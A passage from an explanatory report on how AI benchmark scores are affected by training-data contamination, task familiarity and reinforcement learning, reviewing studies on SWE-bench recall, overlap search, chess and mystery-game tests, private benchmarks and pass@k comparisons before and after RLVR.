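All three models reproduced reference fixes or problem text for some tasks. Given only the ID of a task about validating usernames, Gemini returned details of the description, the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a code comment from another fix word for word. GPT-5.2 included a check for a missing password, which was in the original fix but not in the prompt. The rest of its answer is weaker evidence of recall, because the prompt said that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which nearly gives the fix away.

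The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much, because OpenAI didn't publish rates. An adaptive search for the worst cases also doesn't measure how often a model relies on memory in ordinary use. OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and found much rarer and milder cases. No model produced a complete reference fix verbatim there, so the procedure doesn't find severe contamination on every benchmark.

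Ordinary problem solving provided a better example of memory affecting a score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A sensible fix that used any other name would have failed, so GPT-5.2 probably passed because it remembered the name. The same could happen on many other tasks. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found that 35.5% had tests enforcing details of the original implementation.

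However, a model could learn from release notes when Django added a parameter, without having seen the benchmark. That knowledge would be useful to anyone working with Django.

The GAIR researchers found similar behaviour in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from Moonshot AI. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, the model's output included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. This happened on one task with its predecessor, Kimi K3. For example, when the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonizing a tune in the style of Bach, its answer included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. An automatic judge produced the counts, and a model could guess some of the requirements. Choirs, for instance, have fairly standard ranges.

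It's also unclear how K3.1 Pro learned the rules it couldn't guess. Its training text may have included the test files. If Moonshot instead used the tasks for RLVR, attempts that broke a hidden rule would have lost reward, and the model could have learned the rule without reading it. Stating a hidden rule is therefore weaker evidence that the task was in the training text than reproducing the odd wording of a published solution.

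### Remembering a task or knowing the project

A model may do well on SWE-bench because it remembers the tasks or because it thoroughly knows the 12 projects they come from. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam tried to separate these possibilities in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and a bug report, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing.

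Accuracy ranged from 60% to 76% across models on SWE-bench Verified, but was below 53% on 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including pandas and PyTorch. The gap remained after the researchers excluded reports that already contained file paths. They also tested recent issues from the projects in SWE-bench. Most of these issues were newer than the benchmark, and accuracy was 50% to 68%.

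Much of the drop from 76% to 53% seems to come from the models knowing where things are in Django or scikit-learn, since they did nearly as well on recent issues from the same projects. That is closer to task familiarity than to item recall, though the drop could easily be mistaken for the effect of memorizing the benchmark. The projects also differ in other ways, and naming the right file is presumably harder in a codebase as large as PyTorch's. The smaller gap between SWE-bench Verified and the rest of SWE-bench, where accuracy was 57% to 71%, may also exist partly because OpenAI had experts remove tasks with unclear descriptions from the Verified set.

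Liang and colleagues have better evidence of item recall from a different test. They deleted the functions that the original fix changed and had the models rewrite them from the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also appeared in the original code. The highest share for any model was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks. On recent issues from the same projects, it was 18.2%, about the same as on RefactorBench, a set of code-restructuring tasks from different projects. Knowing a project's style should help with its recent issues too, so the extra overlap on the benchmark tasks probably comes from having seen those fixes.

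In a third test, run only on SWE-bench Verified, Liang and colleagues gave models just the code immediately before each change. The share of tasks in which a model reproduced at least one changed block exactly ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. A changed block may be a single line, so we don't know how many matches were good guesses.

### Searching the training data

With open training data, researchers can search for the test problems directly. The usual method is overlap search, which splits a test item into short runs of consecutive tokens and flags any training document that contains one of them. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 tokens. A match also shows which stage of training included the text, which probing a finished model rarely does. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles,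 in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3's Instruct model. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

Overlap search fails when someone rewords the problem. "What are the last two digits of 7 to the power 222?" is equivalent to our remainder problem, but the two share no long run of tokens. A German translation would share almost nothing except the numbers.

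To find rewordings, Spiesberger and colleagues converted test items and training documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that tend to be close together when texts have similar meanings. A language model then judged whether the closest pairs were equivalent. The search covered Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier training text. Every MBPP exercise had at least one equivalent, as did 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The researchers then ran published filtering methods on the equivalent pairs. No single method removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

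The definition of "equivalent" is broad and includes any training document that poses the same task or a more general one, or that supplies the main idea needed for the solution. One MBPP exercise involves flattening a nested list, which programmers do often, so it would be surprising if a large collection of code didn't contain an equivalent. In cases like this, contamination is hard to distinguish from familiarity with the task.

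There is some evidence, though, that equivalents have a distinct effect. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on documents that were merely close to MuSR questions hardly changed its MuSR score. In a separate run, the researchers mixed artificial rewordings into the data at 4 items in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate, and accuracy on MuSR questions that had no rewording in the data rose by 10 to 11 points.

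Higher accuracy on the items a model has seen than on the rest isn't enough to show recall, because the seen items may be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have an equivalent in the training data, so a model would do better on the "seen" problems even if it had memorized none of them.

### Two accidental exposures

In July 2026, the developers of Soofi S, an open model for German and English, disclosed that they had trained it on reworded test questions. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), they had intended to include paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but the site that hosts it labels its test questions "train" by default. The developers' software selected data by label, so it included these test questions. Outsiders who examined the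 published dataset noticed the mistake.

The paraphrases, in English and machine-translated German, were part of a dataset that made up about 0.05% of the mid-training data. Soofi S's score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during mid-training, with no jump when the questions appeared. Its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points over the same period, so the GPQA gain looked normal. The developers concluded that, on a model's progress curve, exposure to diluted paraphrases can look just like real improvement.

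We know more about this exposure than about almost any other, including its stage, its cause and the approximate amount of data. But nobody can say how much of the 11-point rise it produced, because no copy of Soofi S went through the same phase without the GPQA questions. The developers withdrew the GPQA scores and now check which part of each benchmark is meant for training, which would have prevented the mistake. They also screen their data with overlap search, though that might well have missed it.

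The coding-software company Cursor disclosed a different kind of exposure the same month, when it released Grok 4.5, a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from real sessions in its code editor, according to the research group Epoch AI. A footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model has an advantage on CursorBench because its training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Cursor calls the exact impact "unclear" and left the score out of its announcement.

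Although a snapshot of a codebase isn't a set of questions and answers, it could contain some of the solutions, or it could simply make the model familiar with the project, as the models in Liang and colleagues' study seemed to be with Django. Cursor has removed the snapshot from the data for future models. But Grok 4.5 also trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with coding agents. If the next model trains on similar data, it will still have seen many examples of the kind of work that CursorBench tests.

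### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Researchers can also start from a model's answer and look for matching training text. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace does this for Olmo models by finding long stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training data. If a response to our remainder problem contained a distinctive sentence from a web page in that data, OLMoTrace could find the page. The tool would miss a solution that the model had reworded, and a match on a common phrase such as "leaves a remainder of 1" would be weak evidence that the answer came from that text.

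Another approach measures how closely the model's word choices follow the statistics of its training text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, applied it to OLMo 2. For each token in a chain of reasoning, they took the model's 20 most probable candidates and counted how often each one followed the preceding words in the pre-training data. The score is the rank correlation between those counts and the model's probabilities. A score near 1 means the model ranks the candidates in nearly the same order as the counts do. Similar scores measure the influence of words in the question and in earlier parts of the answer.

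In one example, the model miscounted how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrote "appearing 5 times". The preceding words scored 0.81 and the question scored 0.03, which suggests that the model followed a common phrase instead of counting. In some settings, the immediately preceding words were the strongest influence on up to 67% of wrong tokens. These scores help diagnose errors, but a high score doesn't show that the model had seen the problem, because any language model learns which words usually follow which.

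Influence functions try to estimate cause and effect. For a training document z and a response y, the influence is approximately

I(z, y) = −∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. I(z, y) estimates how the loss on y would change if z had counted slightly more in training. A negative value means z made the response more probable. With item recall, we would expect a few documents containing the problem or its solution to have most of the influence, while with task familiarity the influence should be spread over many documents that use the same method.

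For a large model, H has too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it. They usually search only a sample of the training data, which can easily leave out the page that mattered. When applied to pre-training text, the method can't measure what RLVR contributed. Measuring that would require the rollouts and rewards from the reinforcement learning run, which developers release even less often than their training text.

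## Testing on new, altered and undisclosed tasks

Outside testers who don't know what a model has seen can give it something it can't have seen. The easiest way is to write a new problem of a familiar type. Changing the exponent in our remainder problem, for example, rules out item recall, provided the new question isn't already online, but the model can still rely on task familiarity or RL-trained skill.

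Altering a task's rules challenges a model whether its skill came from pre-training or RLVR. For example, we could ask for the last two digits of 7²²² written in base 9, which means finding the remainder after dividing by 81 instead of 100. The remainder is 37, or 41 in base 9. Looking for the repeating cycle still works, but far fewer web pages or RLVR problems are likely to cover this case. The altered question is also harder, because the remainders of powers of 7 repeat every 27 steps when we divide by 81 but every 4 steps when we divide by 100. A model that does worse in base 9 may simply have had more arithmetic to get wrong. A better comparison would be a base-10 question with a long cycle, such as one about the last two digits of powers of 3, which repeat every 20 steps.

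Testers can also keep the type of task secret. A developer that doesn't know the task can't collect text about it or build a checker for it, so deliberate preparation is unlikely. The model still has whatever it learned from similar tasks.

### Problems newer than the model

The easiest way to test a model on new problems is a date split, in which testers use problems published after the model's training or compare its scores on older and newer ones. Part I of the 2025 AIME looked like a clean test for models that already existed when students took the exam. Several small models scored between 25% and 50%, which was surprising because they still had trouble multiplying three-digit numbers.

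However, a problem identical to the first question was already on Quora. The question asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, which equals 9(b + 7) − 56. So b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49, and the answer is 70. A model could have recalled the answer from Quora or worked it out by subtracting a multiple of b + 7, a standard trick in such contests.

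Part I has 15 questions, so an earlier copy of one question can't explain scores of 25% to 50%. But short competition problems with neat answers often resemble older ones, and a date split guarantees only that the exam paper is new, not that every problem in it is. Testers can avoid earlier copies more reliably by generating problems at random, as Wu and colleagues did with a set of arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation.

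Date splits are also useful in cybersecurity, where old flaws often have public write-ups. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because exposure to historical vulnerabilities might have affected these scores, OpenAI built a new version of the test from June to August 2026. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

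Some of the 61-point drop may well come from training on text about the older flaws, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Testing a model whose training ended before either set became public would help separate the two explanations. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, difficulty would explain at least part of the drop.

### What models learn about chess from text

Testers have more control with chess than with tasks chosen by date, because a program can generate as many new positions as they want and a chess engine can grade every move. Language models' training text also includes plenty of chess. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes a December 2023 OpenAI paper on GPT-4's pre-training data. The chess games it included were written as lists of moves and came only from players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong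 club player.

That exposure didn't make OpenAI's chat models play chess well. Willison was commenting on a puzzle the blogger Dynomight raised in 2024. Most language models played terribly, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older model that continues a text, played much better. Dynomight then got GPT-4o to play almost as well by including three examples in the prompt and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing its next. So GPT-4o already had much of the ability, but the usual chat format had hidden it. Changing a task's rules often changes its format too, so a low score on an altered task can also result from the format rather than a lack of ability.

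### New positions in ordinary chess

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions that appear in no other source. Epoch's program plays the first six moves on each side at random, then lets the chess engine Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searches the finished game for positions with a single best move that the player missed. The program discards positions where that move is an obvious capture. The model receives each position as a line of text and must name the best move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

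No frontier model had reached 40% when Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64.0%, the best result among 55 models, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Epoch also gave 20 of the puzzles to each of five human players, most of them rated between 1700 and 2400. The best two got 75% right, and the others got between 40% and 50%. These scores are difficult to compare with the models' because each has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and because the sample was harder than the full set, with AI models averaging 5.4 points lower on it.

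The 64% comes from the first version of the benchmark. In October 2026 Epoch AI released version 2, whose scores are similar but not exactly comparable. The new version replaces the AI judge, which extracted answers, with an exact-match check. It also lets a model continue if it reaches its output limit before choosing a move. In the first version, several Claude configurations often ran out of tokens without submitting anything, so part of their apparent weakness at chess came from the test setup.

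The improvement from under 40% to 64% can't come from recalling these positions, unless they leaked. It could come from better general reasoning, more chess in the training text or RLVR on chess. Epoch has published its puzzle generator, and every puzzle has one answer that a program can check, so a developer could generate as many RLVR problems as it wanted. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has done so.

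### From familiar boards to random ones

The position after six random moves and some sensible play still looks a lot like chess. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, went further and graded positions by how close they probably were to the training text. They made 500 of each kind:

- **Familiar** positions come from well-known openings and appear at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
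- **Intermediate** positions come from ten random moves by each side and don't appear in the database.
- **Unfamiliar** positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received a position as text and had to recommend a move. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that broke the rules of chess or that the researchers' software couldn't read as a legal move.

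| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows use coordinate notation, such as e2e4, and the other rows use standard chess notation. Pleiss and colleagues found the same pattern with either notation.

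They also measured move quality in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) by comparing Stockfish's evaluations of the position before and after each move. On familiar boards, GPT-5's legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random legal moves, even with minimal reasoning. On unfamiliar boards, none of the GPT models did better than random without more reasoning, even after the researchers excluded illegal moves.

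A fall in move quality on random boards is hard to interpret. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself without any human games, lost 4 centipawns per move on familiar boards and 54 on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar boards may be harder for any player, or self-play games, like human games, may rarely contain them.

Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on illegal moves, because the rules are the same on every board. They expect a player who knows the rules to slow down on a strange board but still make legal moves. In support, they cite an experiment in which people detected double checks with error rates below 1%, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols. They did not test people on the random boards.

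The boards do differ in how often the player to move is in check, meaning that their king is under attack and only moves that end the attack are legal. The player was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, 3.4% of the intermediate ones and 0.4% of the familiar ones. Depending on the model, positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves on the unfamiliar boards.

The effect is smaller when positions in check are excluded, but GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% on intermediate boards to 51.7% on unfamiliar ones. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of unfamiliar positions in check but in only 0.9% of other unfamiliar positions. Its remaining difficulty was therefore almost entirely with checks, which seems a much narrower problem than failing to apply the rules on unfamiliar boards.

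The researchers limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and it hit the limit on 200 of the 500 unfamiliar boards, usually before giving a move. On the other 300, its rate of illegal moves was still very high, at 54.3%.

Pleiss and colleagues also argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because each 1,000 reasoning tokens reduced GPT-5's losses by 22.5% on familiar boards but only 3.8% on unfamiliar ones. This argument seems weak, because losses can't fall by more than 100%, so using more tokens lowers the average gain per token, and GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on an unfamiliar board compared with 3,400 on a familiar one. In absolute terms, reasoning helped most on the unfamiliar boards, where the share of legal moves rose from 35% to nearly 88%.

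The newest model in the study is from February 2026, and results from later models make the study's broader conclusions look dated. Pleiss and colleagues infer from the GPT models that each generation improves less on unfamiliar tasks than the one before. As further evidence of limits, they note that frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, when it was released. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

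Astra's score rose by 37 points, to 99.9%, with different software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. As noze points out, a score that changes this much with the software measures the whole system. The test setup could therefore easily produce a gap that looks like an effect of familiarity. Success on ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't show which stage of training was responsible, because developers knew what kind of games to expect and could have used similar ones for RLVR.

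### New rules for an old game

Pleiss and colleagues changed the board and kept the rules. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) changed the rules instead, and also controlled the last stage of training, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model. Its main task was GeneralPoints, a card game in which a model has to combine the numbers on four cards to reach a target. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test of new rules, they counted as 11, 12 and 13.

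The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. With reinforcement learning, improvements under the old rule carried over to the new one, while the fine-tuned model struggled. They found the same difference in a visual navigation task. Reinforcement learning also generalized better when they changed the appearance of the images instead of the rules. In the card game, it made the model better at recognizing the cards.

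This is evidence that rewards can teach something more general than the answers to the training problems. But the result may be due as much to damage done by fine-tuning. If every example counts a king as 10, a model can learn to imitate the examples without using the rule in the prompt. Reinforcement learning reweights the model's own attempts, which may leave its existing ability to follow a stated rule intact. If so, earlier training would explain much of the better result under the new rule. Fine-tuning on examples with several card values would be a fairer comparison.

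The title is also too strong as a general claim about fine-tuning. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR stories, its accuracy rose almost as much on the other half as on the half it was trained on. But the other half contained new problems of the same type, which are an easier test than problems with a new rule.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a general skill either. Pleiss and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hwang and colleagues, who trained language models on chess with rewards from a neural network that scored every move. All the models stopped improving far below expert level. Hwang and colleagues attributed this to the models' poor understanding of chess before training, which reinforcement learning alone might not be able to fix. If they're right, how well a model plays after RLVR depends heavily on what it learned from text, as we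 would expect from the interaction in the two-by-two design.

### Keeping the game secret

A developer that sees a chess benchmark can train its models on chess, whatever positions the benchmark contains. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), released in July, makes this kind of targeted training harder. Like Chess Puzzles, it has 100 computer-generated positions, each with a single best move, but they come from a puzzle-oriented variant of a well-known game that Epoch won't name. To keep the game secret, Epoch doesn't publish the prompt, any example positions or the models' transcripts.

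Since the game is well known, models' training data probably includes text about it, and training on other games may help too. The secrecy is also imperfect, because if Epoch runs a model through its developer's servers, the developer might be able to identify the game from its logs.

The useful comparison is between models. A single model's scores on the two benchmarks might differ just because one game is harder. Suppose model A scores 60% on chess and 30% on the mystery game, while model B scores 50% and 45%. (These numbers are invented.) A ranks first on chess and second on the mystery game. Any difference in difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out, and what remains is

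(60 − 30) − (50 − 45) = 25 points

With 100 puzzles in each test, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the 25-point difference is about 10 points. A difference of 25 is therefore fairly good evidence that A has some advantage specific to chess, but a difference of 10 or 15 could easily be due to chance. Noise alone can make two models swap places between the two leaderboards.

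Even a clear gap wouldn't show where the advantage came from. A's developer might have used chess for RLVR, or A's pre-training data might have included more chess games, as GPT-4's did. B might also be unusually good at the mystery game. And if A did equally well on both games, its developer could still have trained it on chess, because some of the skill might carry over to the mystery game.

Testers can also pick a task so obscure that developers are unlikely to have prepared for it. In July 2026, Epoch AI described such a test using the board game Earthborne Rangers. The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played 10 or 30 games and could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted toward their scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't improve with practice and scored far below an expert human, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

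Unlike the chess puzzles, a test like this measures how well a model learns a task during the test. The models' failure to improve suggests that their ability in the first game came from training and the rulebook. Models soon played better, and since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have averaged above the median human, according to Epoch AI. But developers could prepare for the benchmark once Epoch had published it, so the game's obscurity now offers less protection.

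### Whether private tests last longer

Most private benchmarks keep only the questions secret and tell everyone what type of task to expect. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether this keeps a benchmark useful for longer. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to distinguish. For 60 benchmarks, they calculated the index

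S = exp(−(Δ / SE)²)

Δ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of that gap. S is close to 1 when Δ is small compared with SE. S was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and its values were similar for private and public benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding the test data doesn't prevent saturation.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could hardly have detected a difference in saturation between them and the rest. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The study also measured each benchmark's saturation at only one point in time, which gives only indirect evidence about how fast private benchmarks saturate.

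The index also depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For a 500-question test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%, their method gives an index of 0.91, which they class as "very high" saturation. Using the full 500 would give 0.11, which they class as "low". Across their 60 benchmarks, switching to the full number of questions left only 18% in the same class, although the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same.

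Akhtar and colleagues suggest that keeping questions secret stops helping once developers know what kind to expect. This is plausible because secrecy prevents a model from recalling the questions but doesn't prevent developers from using mid-training or RLVR on similar ones. Scores can also converge because the best models are all good at the task, and the index would look the same whether they learned it from text, rewards or leaked questions.

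## Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning

Good results on a new task show that a model has a skill, but not when the model learned it. If a developer releases the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) along with the finished model, researchers can test both on the same problems. If the earlier checkpoint solves a problem in some attempts, RLVR may only have made the model solve it more reliably.

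The result depends on how many attempts each model gets. Suppose a base model solves our remainder problem 2% of the time, and 90% of the time after RLVR. With one attempt each, RLVR will probably seem to have taught the model to solve it. With 256 attempts, the base model's chance of solving it at least once, called pass@256, is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%, and the two models look equally able. Researchers therefore compare pass@k over a range of k. If the RLVR model's advantage disappears as k grows, that suggests elicitation, while an advantage that persists is better evidence that the model learned the skill during RL.

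### Base models catch up with enough attempts

In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the mathematics models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Llama-3.1-8B. The models generally made 128 attempts at each mathematics problem, and 1,024 at each problem in two small competition benchmarks.

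The RLVR models did better than the base models with one attempt, in one case by nearly 30 points. As the number of attempts (k) grew, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On MinervaMath, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although the starting models for those tasks had already been instruction-tuned.

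Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems from a dataset called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others.

| Checkpoint | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
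| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the full run, pass@1 rose a great deal while pass@256 slowly fell. The last 300 steps added 16 points of pass@1 on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. By then the model had been through the 2,000 training problems nearly 30 times, so much of its later progress may have come from learning their answers.

Comparing which problems each model solved gives a similar result. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the RLVR model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the RLVR model solved one that its starting model didn't and missed four that the starting model solved.

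Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could already produce the RLVR model's reasoning, because the RLVR model's solutions have low perplexity under the base model. Low perplexity means that the solution's tokens have a high average log-probability. This is weaker evidence, because the test used only two problems and an average can hide an unlikely but crucial step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never write it.

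RLVR can make a model lose the ability to solve some problems. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the vulnerable problems are those the base model solves only rarely. A small group of rollouts will usually contain no correct attempt at such a problem, so nothing reinforces the rare solution while training on other problems changes the model. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, in *RLVR vs. Distillation*, likewise found that RLVR improved accuracy on easier questions at the expense of the hardest ones.

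In a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a stronger reasoning model from Mistral. They limited their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community. Leading developers have far more compute and have published little that would let others repeat the comparison on their models.

### Training for longer on more kinds of task

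One objection is that these RLVR runs were too short and too narrow. In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia responded with ProRL, a method for training longer on more varied tasks. It penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy, and periodically replaces that copy with a newer one so that training can continue. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Liu's team reported solutions that they didn't find by sampling from the starting model, with the largest gains on tasks where that model had struggled.

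How strong that evidence is depends on the number of samples. Byrnes noted that ProRL's published graphs stop at 256 attempts. If a model fails n times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate s comes from

(1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 256, the limit is about 1.2%, so a model that solves a problem 1% of the time could fail all 256 attempts. With 16,384 attempts, the limit falls to about 0.02%.

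*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included several ProRL researchers, tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised accuracy from 12% to 96% with one attempt, but both the starting model and the ProRL model reached 100% with 2,048. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

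ProRL kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle, however many attempts the researchers allowed. Across 3,404 questions in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these gains and losses could be luck, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may or may not solve it in a given test. But if the two models were equally able, the gains and losses should be about equal, so the net loss is real.

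Later results also show some expansion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that a fair number entered the model's pass@256 range early on. More problems dropped out later, which hid the gains in the total. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model improved its pass@1,024 early in RLVR and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept rising. *Ring-Zero* calls this an expansion of what the model can do, but attributes it to patterns that were "dormant" after pre-training, which sounds much like elicitation.

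RLVR may add more to a model's abilities on tasks that involve several rounds of interaction. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extended pass@k to count both attempts and rounds, and found that the RLVR model pulled ahead of the base model at 64 attempts because of a small set of problems. The ProRL retest used thousands of attempts, so the base model might still catch up if given more than 64.

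It can be easier to extend the range of problems a model can solve by training it on text than by RLVR. Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared RLVR with fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same set of problems. With one attempt on MinervaMath, the RLVR version scored 40.8% and the fine-tuned version 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the RLVR version scored 55.2%, the base model 63.2% and the fine-tuned version 66.9%. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Kim and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's answers sometimes raised accuracy without raising pass@k, and they suspect that pass@k improves only when the answers contain knowledge the model lacked.

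### Whether a jump from zero means a new method

Byrnes has a more basic objection to the ProRL claim. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so no feasible amount of sampling would find a success. If RLVR raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already take, so Byrnes wouldn't call its solution genuinely new, even though it looks like a new ability.

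Byrnes's explanation is a strong argument against treating zero successes as proof that the base model lacked the method. Even after 16,384 failures, we can't tell whether the model is missing a necessary step or takes every step unreliably. A better test would be to give the base model the first few correct steps and measure how often it finds the next one. If it succeeds about 10% of the time at every step, Byrnes's explanation fits. If it almost never finds one particular step, such as step 12, RLVR probably taught the model something more specific.

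The argument is much weaker as a reason to say that RLVR taught nothing new. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so by this standard the base model already contains every solution, including proofs that nobody has found. A 10% success rate per step could also be chance if each step has ten plausible moves. A model that goes from choosing among them at random to choosing correctly 95% of the time has learned to do the task, in the ordinary sense of "learned". Byrnes's argument then depends on redefining "new" to exclude finding the right combination of familiar steps, which is what much original mathematics consists of. The 20-step model fits the definition of elicitation if we look at single steps, but that of RL-trained skill if we look at the whole task.

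The example also leaves out how RLVR would get started, since a model that succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts would effectively never earn a reward. But the same base model would complete a two-step version of the task once in 100 attempts. Practice on short versions could make each step more reliable, and at 80% per step the model would complete the full task about 1% of the time, which gives RLVR enough successes to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum because the problems that most need new reasoning otherwise provide no successful attempts to learn from. ProRL's wider range of tasks may have helped in a similar way.

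### Correct answers from bad reasoning

If evaluators check only final answers, pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which become more likely as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average, and its pass@1,024 would be about 64%. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that often guesses could appear to catch up with an RLVR model without being able to solve the problems.

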